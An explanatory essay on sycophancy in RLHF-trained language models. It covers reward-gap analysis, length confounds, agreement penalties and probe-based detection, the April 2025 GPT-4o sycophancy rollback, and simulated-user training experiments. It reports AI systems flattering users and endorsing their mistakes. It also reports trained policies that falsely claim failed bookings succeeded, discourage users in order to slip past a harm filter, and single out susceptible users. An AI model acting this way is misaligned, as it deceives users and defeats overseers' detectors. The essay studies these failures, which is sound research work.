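The last column is the more worrying case. A developer who tests the reward model with light optimization would see sycophancy decline, but training harder on the same reward would produce a policy that almost always agrees. The rare responses could be unusually persuasive arguments for the user's mistake, like the paragraphs that Sharma's team selected from 4,096 attempts. However, the formula describes the ideal optimum, and a real training run might not sample such rare responses often enough to learn from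 them.

### From biased choices to a biased reward

The reward gap has to come from somewhere, and in RLHF the obvious source is the people who compare responses. Shapira and colleagues measure their bias on a prompt by averaging the log-odds that people choose an agreeing response $y_1$ over a correcting one $y_0$:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

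In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two rewards. If Bradley-Terry describes people's choices exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then $B$ equals the average reward gap. Weak optimization will therefore increase agreement if the bias is positive.

$B$ can be negative even when agreement wins a majority of votes. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$. The reward model would therefore score agreement slightly lower on average.

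Real choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues give a bound for this case. If every choice probability lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's probabilities are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, then the reward gap is at least $B - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With δ = 0.1 and a bias of 0.32, like the lead estimated for HH-RLHF, the bound guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below three percentage points. The paper also gives a four-response counterexample in which the bias is 0.316 but the reward gap is −0.066. It relies on circular preferences, in which people prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

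Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the mistake in it. If so, having someone else judge would reduce sycophancy. The conjecture fits the data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions and show a large preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But Chatbot Arena differs from the other datasets in many ways, and nobody seems to have tested the conjecture by changing only who judges.

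### Separating length from agreement

Agreeing responses might have a higher reward only because they are longer. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, separates this possibility from the rest. With $L$ as the length of the response,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A, r \mid L)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid L],\ \mathbb{E}[r \mid L]\big)$$

The within-length part, the first term on the right, compares agreeing and correcting responses of the same length. The between-length part arises when responses of some lengths agree more often and also have a higher or lower average reward. Shapira and colleagues do not make this split, which comes from applying the identity to their weak-optimization condition. Replacing $r$ with $w$ gives the same split for the exact condition.

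In an invented example, a response earns a reward of 1 for being long and another 0.5 for agreeing. The starting policy produces four kinds of response:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | probability 0.3, reward 1.5 | probability 0.2, reward 0.5 |
| Corrects | probability 0.2, reward 1.0 | probability 0.3, reward 0 |

The average reward is 0.75 and half of the responses agree, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = (0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5) - 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.175$$

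Among long responses, 60% agree, and the covariance is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. Among short responses, 40% agree, and the covariance is also 0.12. The within-length part is therefore 0.12, and the between-length part is the remaining 0.055. Comparing only responses of equal length would remove the between-length part and leave 69% of the total.

Removing the reward for length from training has a similar effect. With the full reward, agreement rises from 50% to 66% at λ = 1 and to 92% at λ = 0.25. Without the reward for length, it still rises to 62% and 88%, as in the earlier example with two responses. The correction helps slightly, but most of the false agreement in this example is unrelated to length.

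The between-length part can also be negative. If the agreeing responses are usually the short ones, the probabilities in the table become 0.2 and 0.3 for agreement, and 0.3 and 0.2 for correction. The within-length part is still 0.12, but the between-length part is −0.045 because the reward for length favors corrections. The total is only 0.075, and removing the reward for length would make agreement grow faster.

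Which case applies depends on the prompts and the reward model. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports a correlation of +0.178 between length and sycophancy score across 1,200 responses. The correlation was as high as +0.548 for requests in which the user appealed to authority, but −0.163 for those in which the user wanted flattery, because the most sycophantic replies there were short and effusive. The models that scored the responses may have given longer ones higher scores because of their length, so the positive correlations could be partly an artefact. With newer reward models that penalize verbosity, the between-length part would be negative if agreeing responses were longer.

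Lamparth and colleagues also measured how length and sycophancy are associated in eight language models. They regard such associations as a precondition for a correction to move the pressure from one bias to another. They prove that the usual linear correction, which estimates how much the reward depends on length and subtracts that amount, does not change the reward's linear dependence on the other measured features for the responses used in the estimate. In the invented example, the 0.5 for agreement therefore does not change.

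### The test with agreeing and correcting responses

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favor agreement, using prompts that Sharma's team had built from factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user where necessary. They then scored all 128 with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

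Corrective responses had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing responses did on roughly 30% to 40%, which is often enough to matter. This share was slightly larger when the user disputed the model's answer and similar across the benchmarks and reward models. It doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps, and on some prompts with a gap near zero, chance could have determined which type of response had the higher average.

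The second part of the test checked whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimization changes agreement. The team split the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model, this time without instructions to agree or correct. As N increased, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative one.

This result follows partly from the design, because the same reward model determined the sign of the gap and selected the responses. It still shows that a gap measured on staged responses from one model carried over to ordinary responses from another. The average reward also predicted the direction under best-of-N, although the exact condition for best-of-N depends on ranks and could have given a different direction.

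Shapira and colleagues also found that a public model trained with PPO agreed with users more often than the supervised model it came from. This is weaker support because they don't report which reward model its training used. The three reward models in the test favored correction on most prompts, so if this one was similar, one might have expected agreement to fall on most prompts.

Some prompts don't clearly contain a false belief. The paper shows detailed rewards for three prompts, one of which asks "What is your favorite color?" and has the user suggest blue. The list of prompt types also includes 1,817 prompts, out of about 8,300, in which the user suggests the correct answer. The team may have left these out, since the paper describes the test as concerning incorrect stances. If they were included, part of the measured preference would be for agreeing with users who were right.

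The team did not match the responses by length, as they acknowledge in an appendix. They also warn there that the two instructions may have produced different styles, such as a more encouraging tone in the agreeing responses. The 30% to 40% therefore combines the within-length and between-length parts, and the team doesn't report the lengths needed to separate them.

The paper prints only one pair of responses, about whether muscle turns into fat. The agreeing response has 33 words and the correction has 44. If that were typical, a reward for length would have worked against agreement, and the figure would understate how often the reward models favored agreement at equal length. One pair can't establish this, but the test produced 128 scored responses for every prompt, so anyone with the data could group them by length and calculate both parts.

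### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing false agreement. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that training on a corrected reward yields exactly this policy:

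$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - c\,A, \qquad c = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty $c$ divides the weight of every agreeing response by $m_1/m_0$, which cancels the growth in the odds of agreement. In the example with two responses and a reward gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and agreement stays at 50%. If corrections already have the higher average weight, the penalty is zero. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false-stance prompts, which keeps agreement from rising on average.

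The penalty only keeps agreement at its starting rate, and Yang's comparison of training stages found that models were already nearly as sycophantic before preference training as after it. The penalty also leaves the relative probabilities among agreeing responses unchanged. When 1% of agreeing responses score 5 and λ = 0.5, a penalty of about 1.7 lowers agreement from 97% to 50%, but the responses that score 5 still go from 1% to over 99% of agreeing responses. If they score highly because they are persuasive, the policy misleads people no more often than before optimization, but far more convincingly.

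Applying the penalty requires knowing when the user is wrong and detecting agreement during training. Without the first, the penalty would also punish agreement with correct users. For detection, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model as judge, a small trained classifier or a linear probe on a model's activations. They warn that any detector will make errors and that a policy may learn to exploit them, especially because a response can endorse a claim through selective framing without stating agreement.

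Suppose, to take another invented example, that a prompt has three equally likely responses: open agreement with a reward of 0.5, a soft endorsement that the detector misses with a reward of 0.4, and a correction with a reward of 0. At λ = 0.25, the probabilities are:

| | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | 33.3% | 55.4% | 33.3% |
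| Soft endorsement | 33.3% | 37.1% | 55.5% |
| Correction | 33.3% | 7.5% | 11.2% |

False agreement of both kinds has risen from 67% to 89% with the penalty, only slightly less than without it. The penalty appears to have worked perfectly because the detector picks up only open agreement, and the share of that hasn't changed.

### Tests of penalties on sycophancy

The paper doesn't test its penalty, but *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) had already tried a similar one. They trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to give each response a sycophancy score, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. After training on about 400 labeled examples, the probe correctly classified 94% of held-out examples. Some of the training examples trained it to treat agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong, because a probe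 trained only on matters of opinion would have penalized all agreement.

In their test, GPT-4 judged a model's feedback on poems. The measure, taken from Sharma's team, was how much more positive the feedback was on texts the user likes than on texts the user dislikes. Under best-of-N selection with up to 32 responses, this difference grew when the reward model UltraRM chose the response, and shrank when the penalty was added.

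With another reward model, Starling-RM, the difference shrank even without the penalty, though faster with it. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that this may be because Starling-RM had learned only from AI-generated preferences, or because it was too small to learn to favor sycophancy. Whatever the reason, the result fits the covariance condition, which implies that optimization does not always increase sycophancy.

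GPT-4's judgments were independent of the probe, so the improvement reflects more than a lower probe score. But the task has no right answer, and some of the probe's training examples were also feedback on poems. Papadatos and Freedman report no control for length. Best-of-N only selects among ordinary responses, so the policy could not learn to evade the probe, as it might in reinforcement learning.

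Fein and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that a linear detector is enough. They found sycophancy in all five of the newer reward models they examined, and tried to remove several biases by deleting a single direction from each model's activations. This worked reasonably well for length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but not for sycophancy. A detector that captures only part of sycophancy would leave the rest for the policy to exploit.

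Another way to apply a penalty is to make sycophancy an explicit item in the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model that scores text with a weighted combination of rubric items. The training data were the language model Gemma's preferences when guided by Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Penalizing that item made three models less sensitive to whether the user liked a text, including for types of text left out of training. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight could avoid inheriting human annotators' biases. The positive weight complicates this suggestion, because the AI judge's preferences favored sycophancy despite written guidance against it.

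## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. Training for the update had used user ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of those ratings, so the best evidence on what such training does comes from studies with simulated users.

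### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI published a short account of the update on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

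Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a milder example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Someone jokingly proposed opening a café that serves soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential.

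The restored version, from late March, was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an older version because doing so would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### The added reward signal

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to memory, the information ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations.

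OpenAI is less certain about why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but the combination may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

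A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 points higher than an agreeing answer, while user ratings score the agreeing answer 0.7 points higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correction leads by 0.1. With the same scores but a 40% share for ratings, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1. If the two answers are equally likely before training and λ = 0.1, training would lower the probability of the agreeing answer from 50% to 27% in the first case and raise it to 73% in the second.

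Other accounts state the cause more confidently. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on conversations that users had liked. Neither account describes a test of this explanation, such as training the same update without the added signal.

If the March version was already sycophantic without the new signal, that signal can't be the only cause of the sycophancy. However, OpenAI describes user ratings as a routine part of its training, so earlier versions may have used them in some other form.

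### Tests before the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations in its deployment process specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

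The A/B test was weak evidence of quality because it wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If users rate flattering responses higher, a flattering model will do well on both the reward and the A/B test. Flattery could also raise the other metrics, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

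Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to the New York Times report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI went ahead because users in the A/B test had responded well.

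It was reasonable to describe part of the problem, such as the gushing language, as one of tone and style. But telling someone that a bad plan is good is a mistake in any tone.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement, it promised to weight feedback toward long-term satisfaction. This weighting could help when a bad answer has consequences the user notices later, as in the simulated shop that Liang and colleagues studied, but it would help less if people stay satisfied because the model keeps flattering them.

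### Length and outside measurements

People complained about flattery and validation, not about long answers. But neither of OpenAI's statements reports answer lengths or compares answers of equal length. Praise adds words, so the updated model may have written longer answers, which may explain some of its advantage in the A/B test. The incident therefore can't show how much of that advantage would remain under length control. There was also no answer key, so the judgment that the update was worse rests on users' complaints and on OpenAI's own assessment, guided by its published rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy.

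Outsiders could soon test models for sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* mentions syco-bench, a benchmark that the developer Tim Duffy built to compare models. To measure the withdrawn update, someone would have had to run such a test during the few days it was online, and it is unclear whether anyone did. The sentiment control that Arena added to its regression sorts answers into five levels, from very negative to very positive, so it could adjust votes for an enthusiastic tone, but it would not distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise.

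### Ratings from users and from hired annotators

ChatGPT users rate answers that confirm or reject their own beliefs, whereas hired annotators often judge answers to someone else's questions. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be strongest when the person rating the answer also holds the belief. Annotators also usually compare two answers, so they can choose a good correction over flattery. A user who gives a thumbs-up rates a single answer and may never see the correction they would have preferred.

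Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out another difference between annotators and users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. A user's messages and stored memories can reveal what that particular person wants to hear. The distinction isn't absolute, because annotators sometimes hold the conversations they judge, as the crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF.

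Users and annotators both often rate an answer before it has had any consequences. Still, user ratings cost developers nothing, and a user who has tried a suggested repair knows whether it worked, while an annotator has to guess.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues published their experiments in November 2024, about half a year before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it separately in four settings:

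| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for harmful behavior, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, leave out the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users did it |
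| Politics | The user's question reveals their political views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the policy responded to a sample of these, and a language model playing the user rated every response from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad, rather than from pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

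The original model rarely misbehaved, except in the advice setting. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this training.

Length is an unlikely explanation. In the therapy and booking settings, the instructions for the simulated user described long and repetitive responses as bad. The reward also included a very small length penalty. If it applied to each token, 500 extra tokens would lower the reward by only 0.01 points on the ten-point scale. Williams and colleagues didn't compare responses of equal length, but a false claim that a booking went through can be as short as an honest report of the error.

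The booking setting also has the clearest ground truth, because the tool had always failed. In the therapy and politics settings, GPT-4o-mini rated how harmful the conversations were. In the advice setting, harm was measured by how often the simulated user took the harmful action.

Williams and colleagues built much of the incentive into the simulation. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the rating model that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to give harmful answers despite its safety training if users reward them, but not how often real users do.

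### A small share of susceptible users

Because many people who struggle with gambling would rather hear that they should stop, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to encouragement of harmful behavior, and the others to advice against it. The policy received notes describing gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful behavior while treating the others appropriately.

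The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain why such a small share was enough. The probabilities of responses to a prompt depend on the rewards for that prompt and not on how common it is. If the prompt reveals that a user is gameable, the best policy exploits that user whether the share is 2% or 50%. A smaller share mainly means that training sees fewer examples to learn from. (KTO optimizes a somewhat different objective, so the formula is only a guide here.)

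If the policy can't tell users apart, the share of gameable users matters. For example, if encouragement raised the rating by 4 points with a gameable user and lowered it by 4 with anyone else, and 2% of users were gameable, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 3.84 points. The policy would get a higher average rating by encouraging no one.

The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of users, the policy learned to target people whose notes mentioned red things but not those whose notes mentioned blue ones. In another version, both kinds of users had identical opening situations, so the policy could tell the two kinds apart only by what they said later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

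ChatGPT's memory could provide similar cues, which fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. But no published account shows that the updated model targeted susceptible users. People noticed the flattery almost immediately, which suggests it was widespread.

### Attempted remedies

One attempted remedy was to mix safety data, including comparisons from HH-RLHF, into every round of training. This had little effect on harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

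The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm score. It also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead. The judge's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still missed much of this subtler behavior. Similarly, in the earlier invented example, a penalty on open agreement led to more soft endorsement.

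The results for therapy and politics are harder to explain, because the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, yet the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests detected little of this. Williams and colleagues ran the trained policies on two sycophancy tests from Sharma's team and one test of toxic language. Scores often stayed about the same, even for policies trained only on gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained policies scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer, so a developer who relied on the tests could have thought the remedy had worked.

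In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks what the company would have found if it had tested the GPT-4o update for sycophancy. The simulations suggest that a standard test could have missed the problem. But flattery that ordinary users notice within a day or two should be much easier to detect than behavior aimed at 2% of them.

### Sycophancy in deployed models since the update

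ChatGPT has shown signs of improvement. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking. Two months later, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o. They found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it didn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. These findings are useful evidence about serious cases, but they don't measure how often GPT-5 agrees with mistaken users.

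The incentive to please users also remained. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI later let them choose personalities such as "friendly". In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Published sycophancy rates don't establish whether deployed models in general have improved, partly because they measure different things. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Laban and colleagues in which models changed their answers 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. That figure includes all changes, whether or not the original answer was right. Yang and colleagues used SycEval, a benchmark that distinguishes right-to-wrong changes from wrong-to-right ones, and focused on the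 right-to-wrong changes. If a model first gets 60 of 100 questions right, then changes 20 of those answers and 26 of the wrong ones, it has changed 46% of all its answers but only 33% of its correct ones.

Measured sycophancy also depends on the test method. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that it changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. Researchers also often use a language model as judge without checking whether people would agree with its labels. SycEval varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the model's answer. Other recent work measures different behavior, such as excessive praise in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026).

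Showing that sycophancy has declined would require giving the same prompts to successive models from one developer and scoring the responses with the same validated judge. Studies from 2026 still find sycophancy in small open models and in Google's Gemini models, but they don't establish whether the models people use now endorse false beliefs less often than those of April 2025 did.
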